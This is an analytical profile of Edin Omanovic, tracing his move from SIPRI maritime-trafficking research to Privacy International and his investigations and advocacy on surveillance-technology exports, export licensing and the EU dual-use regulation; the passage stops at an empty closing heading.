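# Edin Omanovic: his career at Privacy International and his work on the surveillance trade

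## From arms-trafficking research to Privacy International

Edin Omanovic is a researcher and campaigner who has worked on the international trade in surveillance technology. Private companies sell this technology, which includes phone interception equipment, spyware and internet monitoring systems, mainly to governments. He started at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies arms, arms transfers and their control. He then moved to Privacy International (PI), a London charity that investigates and campaigns against abusive surveillance by governments and companies. He was a research officer there in the mid-2010s and advocacy director by July 2020. His work at PI has repeatedly addressed whether companies should need a government licence to sell surveillance equipment abroad and whether the European Union should pay for surveillance in countries outside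 it.

Little about Omanovic's personal life is public. In the Fusion profile *Meet the privacy activists who spy on the surveillance industry*, Daniel Rivero described him as "Bosnian-born, Scottish-raised" and living in London. The profile is undated, but Rivero wrote it 25 years after PI was founded in 1990, so it dates from 2015.

### Tracking ships at SIPRI

At SIPRI, Omanovic researched smuggling, much of it by sea. He worked on the Countering Illicit Trafficking–Mechanism Assessment Projects, a small research programme under Hugh Griffiths. Griffiths had done investigative field research in Eastern Europe and the Balkans from 1995 to 2008, according to his SIPRI staff profile, *Hugh Griffiths*. He later joined the United Nations panel that monitors sanctions on North Korea.

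In January 2012 SIPRI published *Maritime Transport and Destabilizing Commodity Flows* (Griffiths and Jenks, 2012), a study of the ships that carry drugs, weapons and sensitive technology. The evidence for Omanovic's part in the programme comes from its preface. There Bates Gill, then SIPRI's director, congratulated the team on the database behind the study and gave special thanks to sixteen people, with Omanovic listed second.

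The team had built the database from a survey in 2010 and 2011, using only open sources such as books, press articles and government reports. It covered more than 2,500 reported cases of trafficking and other illicit activity at sea since the early 1980s. The researchers also collected over 11,000 records of the ships' accidents, safety inspections, and changes of flag, owner and name. They then sorted the incidents by method of transfer and by how complicit or negligent the people responsible for the ship had been.

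Griffiths and Jenks found that most of the ships in reported transfers of arms, drugs and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) flew flags of convenience, meaning that their owners had registered them in states with light regulation. The owners were mainly companies in EU, NATO and OECD countries. Authorities seized the cargo in nearly every reported drugs case and in more than half of the reported cases involving Iran or North Korea, but they rarely seized weapons bound for embargoed destinations in Africa.

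It is hard to tell how much of this was Omanovic's own work. Griffiths and Jenks are the only authors on the title page, so the findings are theirs. The author note to *A recipe for hypocrisy*, an essay he wrote for about:intel eight years later, in 2020, covers the period in one line: he was a researcher at SIPRI, "where he focused on preventing illicit trafficking".

### Privacy International before and after 2011

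Privacy International had had an office and paid staff for only a few years when Omanovic joined. Simon Davies, a privacy campaigner, held its first meeting with a handful of people in the bar of a business hotel in Luxembourg. In its early days it had about 120 loosely attached members and advisers, who disagreed about what "privacy" meant and whether to take on small local disputes or big international policies. Gus Hosein, now executive director, joined in 1996. He told Fusion that the headquarters was a university pub for his first thirteen years.

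In the 1990s the group opposed the Clinton administration's policy on encryption. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 it fought new security laws in the United States and a plan for national identity cards in Britain. Hosein doubted that anyone in the field "had any real successes in that era". Around 2008 donors began to notice the group's work in India, Thailand and the Philippines, and its three staff members started turning it into a charity. It got its first office in 2011, at about the time Davies left. By 2015 it had sixteen employees.

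That growth let PI fund a research arm, under its deputy director Eric King, and a good deal of litigation, with six lawsuits running when Rivero visited. PI had recently won a ruling that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had shared intelligence unlawfully with its American counterpart, the NSA, until December 2014. The court objected to the secrecy of the arrangement, and because the case had made it public, the sharing could continue. GCHQ said that it had lost only on "a transparency issue" and had no need to change anything.

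PI does not oppose all surveillance. Michael Rispoli, its head of communications in 2015, said that governments have to keep people safe but must respect human rights and the rule of law in doing so. PI's *Restraining Protest Surveillance* (2022) describes the charity's aims more broadly, as protecting democracy, defending people's dignity and holding to account powerful institutions that breach public trust. PI has worked with larger organisations on surveillance exports. The Coalition Against Unlawful Surveillance Exports (2015) had eight members, including PI, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Reporters Without Borders.

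### How the Arab Spring made surveillance exports a public issue

Hosein said PI took off with the Arab Spring of 2011. When governments fell, protesters and journalists got hold of files containing the names of their suppliers. Until then the surveillance trade had grown with little outside attention. In *Uncontrolled Global Surveillance*, Maurer, Omanovic and Wagner (2014) cited a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that yearly sales of surveillance tools rose from almost nothing in 2001 to about $5 billion in 2011. They gave three reasons for the growth: demand for intelligence after the 2001 attacks, the amount of data people had begun to generate, and governments' growing reliance on private companies for technology.

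In the best-known case, evidence emerged that a French company, Amesys, had supplied Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya with a system for monitoring internet traffic, and the human rights federation FIDH took the company to court. Omanovic discussed this case and a British one in *New paper recommends how to keep surveillance tech from human rights abusers*, a guest post for the digital rights group Access Now. The UK company Gamma International had exported FinFisher, software that takes over a target's computer or phone, and evidence was mounting that authoritarian governments were using it against activists. According to Omanovic, the two scandals led France and Britain to propose the first international controls on such products, which 41 states adopted in December 2013.

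Exports of this kind began long before 2011. In a comment that Privacy International published in 2016, Omanovic traced the calls for safeguards back to 1979, when it emerged that a British company had sold wiretapping equipment to Idi Amin's government in Uganda. The scale was larger in 2011, when several governments were exposed at once. Their spying apparatus, he said, "largely relied on European surveillance technology", which made it hard for European politicians to disclaim responsibility. It also gave Privacy International, a small London charity, a subject on which governments wanted advice and few people knew both the technology and the licensing rules.

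### Research officer, then advocacy director

The earliest dated record of Omanovic's work in this field is the March 2014 report he wrote with Tim Maurer and Ben Wagner. Privacy International produced it jointly with the Open Technology Institute in Washington and Digitale Gesellschaft in Berlin, and it compares the export rules of Britain, the United States and Germany. One of its notes cites an email from Britain's export control authority to "the author" on 15 November 2013, so the research was under way by then. It is unclear from the note which of the three received the email.

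Soon afterwards, PI's copy of *Behind the rise of the private surveillance industry in Central Asia*, an article Omanovic wrote for the website openDemocracy, gave his job title as Research Officer. The copy is undated but most likely from late 2014 or early 2015, because the article discusses a PI investigation of Central Asia as a recent release, and Rivero placed that investigation "a few months" before his own visit.

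In practice, his job already included advocacy. Rivero saw him come out of a long conference call and explain, "European Commission." Omanovic said PI was advising some of the Commission's members, and that together they hoped for a regulation on surveillance exports "by year's end". The Commission did not publish its proposal until 2016, and PI was still calling him Research Officer when he responded to it.

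There is only one more record of him from the next four years, a letter to the Danish foreign ministry, Omanovic (2017), which has his name and PI email address at the foot but doesn't indicate his position. By 9 July 2020, the date of his essay for about:intel, he was Advocacy Director. The note beside the essay lists his many subjects, including border controls, biometrics, state hacking, sanctions and security aid. An undated author page, Common Dreams' *Edin Omanovic*, gives the same title and the same earlier post at SIPRI.

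He seems to have left PI since. The charity's staff page, *People*, listed 21 people on 27 November 2026. Omanovic was not among them, and nobody listed had the title of advocacy director.

| Date | Post or affiliation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Some time between 2010 and January 2012 | Counter-trafficking team, SIPRI | Griffiths and Jenks |
| March 2014 | Co-author of a joint report by PI and two other groups, no title | Maurer and colleagues |
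| Late 2014 or early 2015 | Research Officer, PI | Omanovic, openDemocracy article |
| 2015 | Researcher, PI | Fusion |
| 2016 | Research Officer, PI | Privacy International, comment on the EU proposal |
| July 2017 | Signs a letter for PI, no title | Omanovic, letter to the Danish foreign ministry |
| 9 July 2020 | Advocacy Director, PI | about:intel |
| 27 November 2026 | Absent from PI's staff page | Privacy International |

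None of these sources gives his education, his current job, the dates he joined and left SIPRI and PI, or the year he became advocacy director.

### From cargo ships to spyware

Omanovic's research on arms trafficking and his later work on surveillance exports involve similar methods. This connection is an inference from the two bodies of work, not his own explanation for the move. Trafficking researchers start with a reported shipment, identify the ship, and trace it through its flags and former names to an owner whom some government could hold responsible. Researchers on surveillance exports work back similarly from a sales brochure or a document from a fallen regime to the manufacturer, and then to the government that licensed the sale or could have stopped it. In 2016, for example, PI wrote to Danish ministers about an export licence for internet surveillance systems bound for China.

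The two fields also overlap in law. Some of the cargoes in SIPRI's database were dual-use goods, and governments control spyware and internet monitoring systems through the dual-use lists. Mark Bromley, a SIPRI specialist on arms export controls, is thanked in both the 2012 study of ships and the 2014 report on surveillance. He had written with Griffiths on air cargo carriers and the small arms trade, according to the SIPRI page for Griffiths and Bromley, and he now directs the institute's programme on dual-use and arms trade control. SIPRI has since published its own work on the surveillance trade, *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025).

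Omanovic's background in arms control probably also shaped the remedy he favored, though he now worked alongside software engineers. Maurer and colleagues noted that many software engineers distrust export controls because of the "Crypto Wars" of the 1990s, the long fight over American limits on exporting encryption. People in arms control, they wrote, tend to see the same controls as a useful brake on governments and manufacturers that want to sell.

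The parallel has limits that matter for his later arguments. Much of the trade that SIPRI tracked broke an embargo or a law, so the problem was enforcement. But many sales of surveillance equipment before 2011 broke no export rule, because no control list covered the product. Port inspectors can also board a ship, whereas Omanovic pointed out in his post for Access Now that companies can send some surveillance products to buyers over the internet, bypassing the usual export checks.

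### Telling his views from the organisation's

PI publishes a great deal without a named author, which makes it easy to credit Omanovic with too much. It is sensible to treat his signed articles, and statements that reporters or PI quote from him, as his views, and unsigned reports as PI's, even on subjects he covered. For example, *The Global Surveillance Industry* (2016) appeared while he was a research officer working on that subject, but its cover credits only PI.

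Omanovic's Access Now byline lists him as the author of *Private Interests: Monitoring Central Asia*, the investigation behind his openDemocracy article, while Rivero treated it as the group's work. It is reasonable to credit him with the research and PI with the publication. Three people from three partner organisations wrote the 2014 report, which does not show who argued for which point. In his directly quoted 2016 comment on the Commission's proposal, he spoke as an officer of the charity ("Privacy International welcomes the intentions"), so the comment is evidence of PI's position as much as of his own.

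## Investigating the companies that sell surveillance

Surveillance companies show their products at trade fairs that usually admit only government officials and law enforcement agencies. PI staff got into these fairs by posing as people in the trade. When Rivero visited PI's office for Fusion, Omanovic was inventing a company for this purpose. He had made a red and black logo, was testing fonts for the business cards, and had started a sparse website. The company's fake address forwarded to PI's real one. He did not know when he would get to use the company, but "we need a lot of these to do our research", he said.

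### Undercover at the trade fairs

Once inside, Omanovic would chat with company representatives, swap cards and pick up brochures. Matt Rice, PI's advocacy officer, put the collection at about 1,400 files. Some brochures advertised devices that let police intercept mobile phones within a certain area, and others described FinFisher. One showed a soldier holding a portable device up to the faces of a group of Arabs, with the caption "Innocent civilian or insurgent?" PI also obtained attendee lists. Bahrain, Sudan and Gaddafi's Libya had sent people to these events, as had the FBI and GCHQ.

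Eric King, PI's deputy director, had started the undercover work. Before joining PI, he worked at Reprieve, a charity that gives legal support to prisoners, including some at Guantanamo Bay. He worried that somebody was monitoring his calls to clients, but nobody could tell him whether this was true. By 2015 his face was too well known for him to go undercover, and Omanovic was one of a few colleagues who had taken over the work.

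King defended the deception by saying that PI had no open way to learn the same things. He told Rivero that police and governments don't talk about surveillance, and that PI's contact with the companies was mostly limited to suing them. He also thought the disguise was easy because hardly any company in the industry does exactly what it claims to do, and one more vague firm gets little scrutiny.

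King estimated that over four years organisers had blacklisted PI or led its people out of a few conferences. Rivero quoted no company or outside critic complaining about the false identities. Using false identities weakens the evidence, because a salesman who believes he is talking to a customer has a reason to exaggerate.

Vendors at the fairs sometimes said things that no company would print. A first-hand account in Index on Censorship describes a vendor who was sure that his company could come to "some arrangement" with a hypothetical customer from North Korea. During a presentation at a similar event, a password forensics company showed a picture of an interrogation chair draped with chains, and its staff joked about using their equipment alongside "other methods".

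### Private Interests: the Central Asia report

To find out what governments had bought, rather than what companies wanted to sell them, Privacy International (PI) needed contracts as well as brochures, and it obtained some in Central Asia. Its 96-page report *Private Interests* covers Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. PI released it on 20 November 2014 after a year-long investigation, according to Eurasianet. The researchers reviewed nearly 100 sensitive documents setting out government contracts and technical specifications. They also travelled to the region and spoke to confidential sources, regional experts, companies, and people the state had spied on.

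PI credited the report to a team of researchers, consultants and technical, legal and policy experts, without naming them. The Center for Public Integrity's *U.S. companies supply eavesdropping gear to Central Asian autocrats* quotes Omanovic on the findings and calls him "report co-author", which fits a team effort better than his Access Now byline does. He was probably one of the main contributors, since he spoke to reporters about the report and wrote an article defending its conclusions.

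Much of the investigation concerned how interception works in the region. According to Privacy International's summary, the five states have adopted versions of SORM, a Russian system that gives security agencies direct access to commercial networks. Phone and internet companies must make their networks compatible with a monitoring node, from which the agency manages interception. Because the node connects directly to the network, the operator has little chance to see or limit what the agency takes. In Kazakhstan the operators buy these nodes themselves. Small local firms usually bid for the work and get the hardware from larger foreign manufacturers. One document listed about 34 switching centres sending voice data to a node.

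Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan also had large monitoring centres. PI reported that the Israeli offices of two multinationals, Verint and NICE Systems, had contracted directly with the KNB in Kazakhstan and the SNB in Uzbekistan, both successors to the KGB, to supply equipment, training and maintenance. At first the centres intercepted telephone calls. In the few years before the report they added deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic as it crosses a network. PI concluded that the agencies could access the communications of the entire population, though it acknowledged that cost and technical limits constrained them.

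According to PI, Verint went further in Uzbekistan and tried to help the authorities read encrypted web traffic, including traffic to Gmail and Facebook. It sought the technology from Netronome, a company in California. The Intercept's *U.S. Firms Accused of Enabling Surveillance in Despotic Central Asian Regimes* (2014) pointed out that it was unclear whether this worked.

The evidence on some other suppliers was thinner. A 2010 document showed that the German company Trovicor had marketed a monitoring centre to Tajikistan's interior ministry in 2009, but not that it had sold one. Kyrgyzstan's centre was "likely" Russian. PI also found that a surveillance system in Kazakhstan ran on broadband equipment made by the American company Juniper Networks, but did not accuse Juniper of complicity.

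PI relied on testimony, mostly from Uzbekistan, to show how surveillance affected people. Journalists and activists there and in exile said that officials had confronted them with their private conversations, and that prosecutors had used transcripts of those conversations, including some Skype calls, in court. These accounts are good evidence that the state was listening, but they don't show which company's equipment it used in any given case.

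### What the companies said

NICE told PI that it provides lawful interception products to police and intelligence organisations but "does not operate these systems" and cannot see what they collect. It declined to discuss actual or possible customers with the *Washington Post*. Netronome said that it had no information on the matter, complied with the law wherever it operated and did not condone human rights violations. An assistant at Verint told the Center for Public Integrity that all the senior staff were travelling and could not be reached. Juniper promised to look into the claim but did not follow up. A few months later Rivero contacted NICE and Verint, along with Gamma and the Swiss firm Dreamlab, which PI had also named, but none of them replied.

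None of these replies contains a denial that a sale took place. That helps PI's case a little, though a company bound by a non-disclosure agreement might say the same things whether or not the allegation was true. The bigger difficulty is that outsiders could not confirm all the report's claims because, as the Center for Public Integrity noted, it leaves many of its sources unlisted. PI told Rivero that it had corroborated what its confidential sources said. It also promised to publish some of the contract documents, and it printed its correspondence with the companies in an annex, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Privacy International highlights surveillance industry role spying on citizens in Central Asia*. The findings based on contracts are therefore better supported than those based on anonymous interviews. One of the latter is Omanovic's statement that, according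 to multiple sources, the Israeli government had approved the transfers. The Israeli embassy in Washington had no immediate comment.

The report drew attention to Central Asian governments' ability to monitor dissent, which The Diplomat (2014) observed had received far less coverage than their open attacks on the press and opposition. Amnesty International (2017) later cited the report in its work on Uzbekistan. Inside PI, Rice called it a "blueprint" because for the first time the charity had put a region's infrastructure and laws together to show how the whole system worked. Omanovic said PI could now take "specific findings and testimonials" to companies and parliamentarians and tell them why they had to act.

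PI wanted Western governments to stop exports to agencies with a record of abuse. Bourgelais argued in *Commonwealth of Surveillance States*, a paper for Access Now, that restraints on Western companies had brought some victories in the Middle East but would not be enough in a region where Russia has such a large presence. PI's findings partly support him, since the region's interception systems follow a Russian design and one of the five governments had probably bought its monitoring centre from a Russian company.

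### Omanovic's own argument

In his openDemocracy article, Omanovic wrote that it was surprising how sophisticated Central Asian states' surveillance technology was and how many foreign companies supplied it, though nobody should be surprised that these states spied on people. He again put the industry's growth down partly to the amount of data people generate. He added that networks and devices were spreading and becoming more complex, so the authorities kept needing new ways into them. He called this "an unaccountable industry facilitating unaccountable surveillance practices", since laws had not kept up and non-disclosure agreements hid the sales.

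He illustrated the danger with the case of Mutabar Tadjibayeva, an Uzbek activist living in France. Uzbek agents had interrogated her repeatedly after she talked on the phone about the 2005 Andijan massacre. He argued that modern systems also reveal a person's whole network of contacts and, with enough data, the workings of a society.

Omanovic argued that governments should refuse to approve exports that risk undermining human rights, and that companies should not wait for governments to stop them. He included the large telecoms firms, because they give the authorities access to their networks as a condition of doing business and so know what those networks are used for.

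He then answered two objections he expected. One was that Western democracies spy too, as the documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had shown. He dismissed this as "what-about-ism", because one party's wrongdoing does not make another's legitimate. The other was that foreign governments have real interests in Central Asia, including energy, trade and the fight against terrorism and trafficking, and that stable regimes protect them. Omanovic accepted that terrorism and trafficking were legitimate concerns but thought it "woefully short-sighted" to meet them by strengthening the secret police. He thought democracy, economic rights and good governance would do more over the long term.

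The weakest part of the article is this last step, where he asserts that repression eventually makes a country less secure but gives no example from the region or elsewhere. A licensing official worried about an attack next month would want more evidence. The argument about complicity doesn't depend on this claim. A company that trains the staff of an agency known for serious human rights abuses to use its monitoring centre shares some responsibility for the results, whether or not the country becomes less stable.

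### The Surveillance Industry Index

PI had been listing surveillance companies for years before it investigated Central Asia. It published its first study of the trade, *Big Brother Incorporated*, in 1995. It reused the name for the *Big Brother Incorporated database* (2011), compiled with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. The Surveillance Industry Index followed in 2013. PI then found a bug in the site's software and took the site down because it feared attacks on users' details.

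The second version of the index went online on 2 August 2016. PI built it with Transparency Toolkit, a group that writes free software for collecting and analysing public data. M.C. McGrath of Transparency Toolkit said the aim was to let people quickly find the technologies likely to affect their own lives. PI released the index with *The Global Surveillance Industry*, a report analysing its contents. In the press release, Omanovic justified publishing by saying that surveillance was one of the most polarising issues of the time and that secrecy had made it "a debate lacking reliable facts".

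The report covers 528 companies, 1,534 brochures and 607 reported transfers of communications surveillance technology. The United States had the most companies, with 122, followed by Britain with 104. Germany had 41 and Israel 27. France had more than 40, according to *Global Surveillance Industry* in International Business Times. Of these five countries, Israel had by far the most companies relative to its population, about one for every 300,000 people. Of the 528 companies, 87% had their headquarters in OECD countries and 75% in NATO states.

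Privacy International compared these figures with SIPRI's data on arms exports. Of the twenty countries with the most surveillance companies, seventeen were also among the world's twenty largest arms exporters. But only 4% of the companies were among SIPRI's hundred largest arms producers, so the two trades overlap mainly by country rather than by company.

The brochures also described products new even to PI's staff, such as Verint's Skylock, which could locate a mobile phone in another country. Rice said that police could already locate phones locally but that he had never seen it "on such a large scale", Common Dreams reported at the launch.

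### How much the numbers can bear

PI found most of the companies at trade fairs its staff attended. The fairs concentrated on intercepting communications, so makers of biometric and video systems are under-represented in its results. Apart from those in South Africa, all the fairs took place in countries whose intelligence agencies cooperate with the NSA on interception. PI acknowledged that it had probably missed Chinese and Russian technology as a result, although companies from both countries do exhibit at most international shows. The researchers also worked largely in English. The high shares for OECD and NATO countries must partly reflect where PI looked, so they are not reliable measurements of the world market.

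The report's data on transfers are incomplete. Only Finland, Britain and Switzerland published useful licensing statistics in 2016, and a licence shows only that a company had permission to export. Most other entries depend on journalists, researchers and leaks. For example, apart from one abandoned project in Syria, all the report's information on Italian exports concerns Hacking Team, whose internal files became public after a hack in 2015. Three other Italian companies also sold intrusion software, but nobody had leaked their files. The 152 recorded transfers to the Middle East and North Africa are also best read as a minimum, and that count relies heavily on the documents found in 2011.

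The number of companies headquartered in a country is a poor measure of sales, because a start-up and a large arms company such as BAE Systems each count once. A company may also do its business outside its home country. Verint has its headquarters in New York State, but PI traced its Central Asian contracts to its Israeli office. Circles, a phone interception company registered in Cyprus and Bulgaria, employed former staff of Israeli surveillance companies and intelligence agencies.

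The value of the trade is also uncertain. Maurer and colleagues cited $5 billion a year for 2011, while Index on Censorship published an estimate of about $3 billion. Privacy International has since written that "no-one really knows" the total.

The index is most useful as a reference work. A journalist who finds a company's name in a leaked contract can look up what the company sells and where else it has reportedly sold it. This requires current data, and PI promised at the launch to update the index regularly. But in November 2025, PI's introductory page on the industry still gave the May 2016 figure of 528 companies.

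Others have continued the mapping. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traced the connections between 435 entities in 42 countries. It covers only spyware, a small part of what PI catalogued, and it counts entities instead of companies, so the two totals can't show whether the industry has grown. Its attention to connections is an advantage for studying a firm like Circles, whose country of registration reveals little about who is behind it.

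## The case for controlling surveillance exports

Omanovic argued for export controls at length in his July 2020 essay for about:intel. It was one of three contributions to the site's *Export Control* debate, on how far governments can and should restrict sales of surveillance technology abroad. He complained that democracies criticise repressive governments for spying on their people while remaining the main exporters of the tools those governments use. He called this a "race to the bottom" in which democracies use other countries' behaviour to justify their own.

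He began with human rights, writing that China's surveillance of Xinjiang could become a blueprint for other governments unless sales of the most invasive technology to the worst abusers stopped. He then argued that exporting countries also damage their own security, because long-term security and prosperity depend on accountable government, which these tools undermine. A more direct danger is that governments can use the malware they buy to spy on other countries' leaders, companies and intelligence agencies, as well as on their own exiles. They run almost no risk in doing so because malware is hard to trace to its source.

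Omanovic gave no example of this last danger, but later evidence supports him. Bromley and Maletta report that spyware users have targeted government officials. The argument is stronger for spyware than for equipment that connects to a country's own phone network, such as the monitoring centres PI found in Central Asia. Such equipment mainly threatens people inside the country, so the case for controlling it has to rest on human rights.

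Omanovic did not think trade controls would be enough. He thought courts, telecoms operators, investors and standards bodies also had a role, and he wanted democracies to attach conditions to their security aid.

### How a licence works, and why sanctions can't replace it

Export licensing starts with a list of products. Much of the list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum in which 42 states agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. Its decisions are not legally binding, so members write them into their own law, and EU states do so through a common dual-use regulation. Bromley (2020) traces how surveillance equipment got onto the list in *A search for common ground*. In 2012 and 2013, members added mobile phone interception equipment, intrusion software (the category that covers spyware) and systems for monitoring internet traffic. They added monitoring centres and digital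 forensics in December 2019, after several years of argument.

A company whose product matches an entry must apply to its government before exporting it. Since 2016, officials from several British ministries have handled applications together in the Export Control Joint Unit (UK government, 2018). They check each one against eight criteria, including human rights, regional conflict and the risk that the goods will end up with somebody else. Under the human rights test, set out in Leigh Day's *Legal action threatened against government for export of surveillance equipment*, the government must refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the goods for internal repression, and must take special care over countries with serious violations.

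In 2018 officials processed over 16,500 applications for standard export licences covering goods of all kinds, 83% of them within 20 working days, according to the UK government (2019). A government can also restrict how the buyer uses the goods, but it then has to find out whether the buyer complies. Omanovic, who by then led PI's state surveillance programme, discussed this problem in February 2019 when he gave evidence to the MPs who scrutinise arms exports. In the Committees on Arms Export Controls' *Oral evidence* (2019), one MP recalled ministers saying that Britain did no auditing overseas, only remote checks. Omanovic thought monitoring might be possible for nationwide internet surveillance systems, because they need maintenance and training and the supplier's engineers may be on site.

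Unlike licensing, sanctions ban certain dealings with a named country, company or person, so there is no application to judge. By 2020 the EU had used them to ban exports of many surveillance products to Iran, Myanmar, Syria and Venezuela. Omanovic considered sanctions useful but too selective. He wrote that governments impose them for political reasons, often temporarily, and have punished Iran or China but not neighbours with "equally shameful human rights records". Licensing rules are more consistent because they apply to a product wherever it is going.

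Sanctions can act faster than export controls, an advantage Omanovic did not mention. Adding monitoring centres to the control list took years, whereas Bromley and Maletta credit sanctions with hitting spyware makers quickly after cases of misuse. This is a reason to use both sanctions and export controls, and Omanovic did not propose giving up sanctions.

### The British figures

His main evidence that licensing was failing came from Britain, which first included surveillance technology in its published licence data in 2015, as Griffin (2016) reported in *The Independent*. In the essay, Omanovic cited a 2019 PI review of 284 licence applications made between 2015 and September 2018. The government had refused nine of them, about 3%, over a risk of internal repression. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, classed only 21% of the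 destinations as "Free". In 2019 he had given MPs similar figures ("close to 300" applications and nine refusals) and told them the repression test was acting as "a rubber stamp".

The figures support a weaker claim than that phrase. Nine counts only the refusals on one ground, so the government did not necessarily approve the other 97%. It may have refused some applications for other reasons, such as national security. Martin Butcher of Oxfam told the same hearing that, as he understood it, most refusals came from mistakes in the application. The total number of refusals could therefore be well above nine without the government being any stricter about human rights.

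The figures also exclude companies that never applied because they expected a refusal. If there were many such companies, a low refusal rate could be a sign that the rules were working.

The 21% figure is also easy to misread. Freedom House has a middle category, "Partly Free", so the remaining 79% did not all go to dictatorships. Omanovic does not make clear whether a country with ten applications counts once or ten times, and he calls the 284 applications "exports", although some of them failed. Declassified UK's similar figure, 283, counts licences granted since 2015, so dividing it by 284 would not give an approval rate.

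The destinations of the approved equipment are better evidence for his conclusion. The Independent found that over five years ministers had approved more than £75 million of interception equipment and similar exports to 17 states rated "not free", with the United Arab Emirates the biggest recipient at £11.5 million. According to data PI gave Motherboard, the government had granted most applications to sell phone interception devices to countries such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Omanovic gave MPs the example of Bangladesh. Britain granted a licence in December 2018 even though PI had reported that the security services there were using surveillance technology against student and opposition protesters.

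In a defence quoted by PoliticsHome, the government said it judges every application case by case on up-to-date information, including reports from NGOs. Omanovic thought the test itself was the problem. He told MPs that it was designed for military goods and suited surveillance equipment badly. He wanted officials to examine the buyer's legal framework as well, and to have guidance on how to do it. The proposal is sensible because the harm from an interception system depends heavily on who may authorise its use and who checks them. Omanovic acknowledged that many of the countries he was worried about would not meet international standards, so his proposal would come close to banning exports to them.

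### Objections to export controls

When states added intrusion software to the list, security researchers and companies protested that the wording also covered tools for testing defences and ways of reporting software flaws. This is a serious problem, because a researcher may have to send a working attack to a software maker abroad to prove that a flaw exists. If that requires a licence, the control would leave users exposed to hacking while the application is processed.

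Omanovic accepted in the essay that technical definitions are hard to get right and can catch tools needed for research and defence, but he offered no better wording. In his evidence to MPs, he separated equipment that intercepts calls or reads internet traffic from products that protect networks, and sided with the exporters on the latter. He criticised a new British licence for encryption products because it was harder to apply for than a single licence and required companies to hand over sensitive technical details. His distinction works for finished products sold to police but is less useful for the code inside them, since an attacker and a tester can use the same exploit.

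Another objection is that if one country refuses a buyer, the buyer will go to another. If Britain blocks a sale, a Chinese, Israeli or Russian company may make it instead, so Britain loses the business and any influence over the buyer, and nobody is safer. Omanovic called this argument relevant but "often overstated", because the four countries with the most surveillance companies were the United States, Britain, France and Germany. If that ranking comes from PI's index, his reply is weak, because the index has little coverage of Chinese and Russian companies.

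More recent figures support Omanovic's case better. Bromley and Maletta counted 188 makers of spyware and other cyber-surveillance tools, and found that 43 states, home to 68% of these companies, have committed to using export controls to prevent transfers that might enable human rights violations. A buyer may need only one supplier, but it would have far fewer to choose from if all 43 states blocked exports to it.

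Licensing also depends on governments that want their companies to export. Under the British criteria, officials must give "full weight" to economic and commercial interests, although these are not supposed to override a risk found under any single criterion. Roy Isbister of Saferworld, which campaigns on arms exports, told MPs that the more money was involved, the more the government struggled to follow its criteria. A sceptic could conclude that a licence mostly gives official approval to a sale that would have gone ahead anyway.

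Omanovic agreed with much of this. He wrote that export controls leave national authorities "significant scope" to put economic and diplomatic interests above human rights. He proposed reforming the rules, and PI likewise campaigns for export laws that can stop risky sales and force governments to disclose more. Such reform only works if governments agree to limit their own discretion.

### Where Bromley was more cautious

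Bromley's essay came out five months before Omanovic's, and Omanovic cited it with approval, including its point that export controls are one policy tool among several. They also agreed that governments were using the controls for a purpose they were not designed for. In his about:intel essay, Bromley explained that dual-use controls exist mainly to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

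Omanovic called the record of democratic governments "dismal", but Bromley thought the success of the controls was still unclear, because governments had no general duty to report what they licensed. Bromley wanted the EU to assess how states had applied the existing controls, and to work out which problems suited export controls and which needed other methods, such as industry standards. He also took seriously the view of most EU governments that export controls could not do everything the Commission and Parliament were asking of them. Omanovic saw the negotiations over the controls as "a once-in-a-generation opportunity".

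Bromley was right that the evidence was thin, but governments held the missing evidence and many would not release it. In 2017, 11 of the 28 member states refused to give licensing information to *The Correspondent*, according to Amnesty International's *New EU Dual Use Regulation agreement ‘a missed opportunity’ to stop exports* (2021). Waiting for better data would have rewarded the governments that withheld it. Bromley has since become more positive, writing with Maletta in 2025 that controls and sanctions have "yielded significant results". They list benefits including agreed technical definitions, records of who exports what, and grounds for prosecuting companies. These are real gains, but they don't show how many harmful sales the controls have stopped.

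### The 2021 regulation

Omanovic says PI was already advising members of the European Commission on the new rules in 2015. But the EU had begun its review in 2011, as its existing regulation required, and a committee of the European Parliament called for controls on surveillance exports in 2012. Other groups were lobbying too, and in June 2020 Human Rights Watch (2020) and seven other organisations urged the governments holding up stronger rules to drop their opposition. So many people were involved over a decade that it would be wrong to credit the outcome to PI, let alone to Omanovic.

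The regulation took effect in September 2021. Under its "catch-all" clause, a company may need a licence even for an unlisted surveillance product if the buyer may intend to use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. The clause depends largely on exporters to report this risk, even though doing so endangers their own sales. SIPRI has found that the clause has been used only to a limited extent. Governments must also "take into account" human rights considerations when they decide on a licence, and the Commission must publish yearly data on applications and decisions.

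For *Looking the Other Way* (2026), Human Rights Watch sent freedom of information requests to licensing authorities in all 27 EU member states. Seven states supplied data, while France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain refused or did not answer. The data showed that Bulgaria licensed exports of intrusion software, phone interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022, after security researchers documented the Azerbaijani authorities' use of such tools against journalists and activists. Poland licensed exports of interception systems to Rwanda in 2023. The data did not name the companies or products, and Human Rights Watch did not trace any particular abuse to these exports.

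The Commission's reports would not have revealed either case. In guidelines issued in January 2024, the Commission asked states to list applications by type of product and, separately, by destination, and to give only totals for approvals and refusals. A reader might learn that a state had received applications to export spyware and applications to export to Rwanda, but not whether the spyware was for Rwanda. Human Rights Watch could work out the Polish case only because Poland had received applications for just one type of technology and refused none. The Commission said that so few companies export these products that more detail might identify them.

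The Swedish company MSAB makes tools that bypass a phone's passcode and extract its data, and trade records show exports to India every year from 2023. The Swedish licensing authority told Human Rights Watch that such tools may also fall outside the controls because they are not "specially designed" for covert surveillance. Such a narrow definition addresses the security researchers' objection, but it also excludes equipment that police can use against journalists.

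### Did controls fail, or were they too weak?

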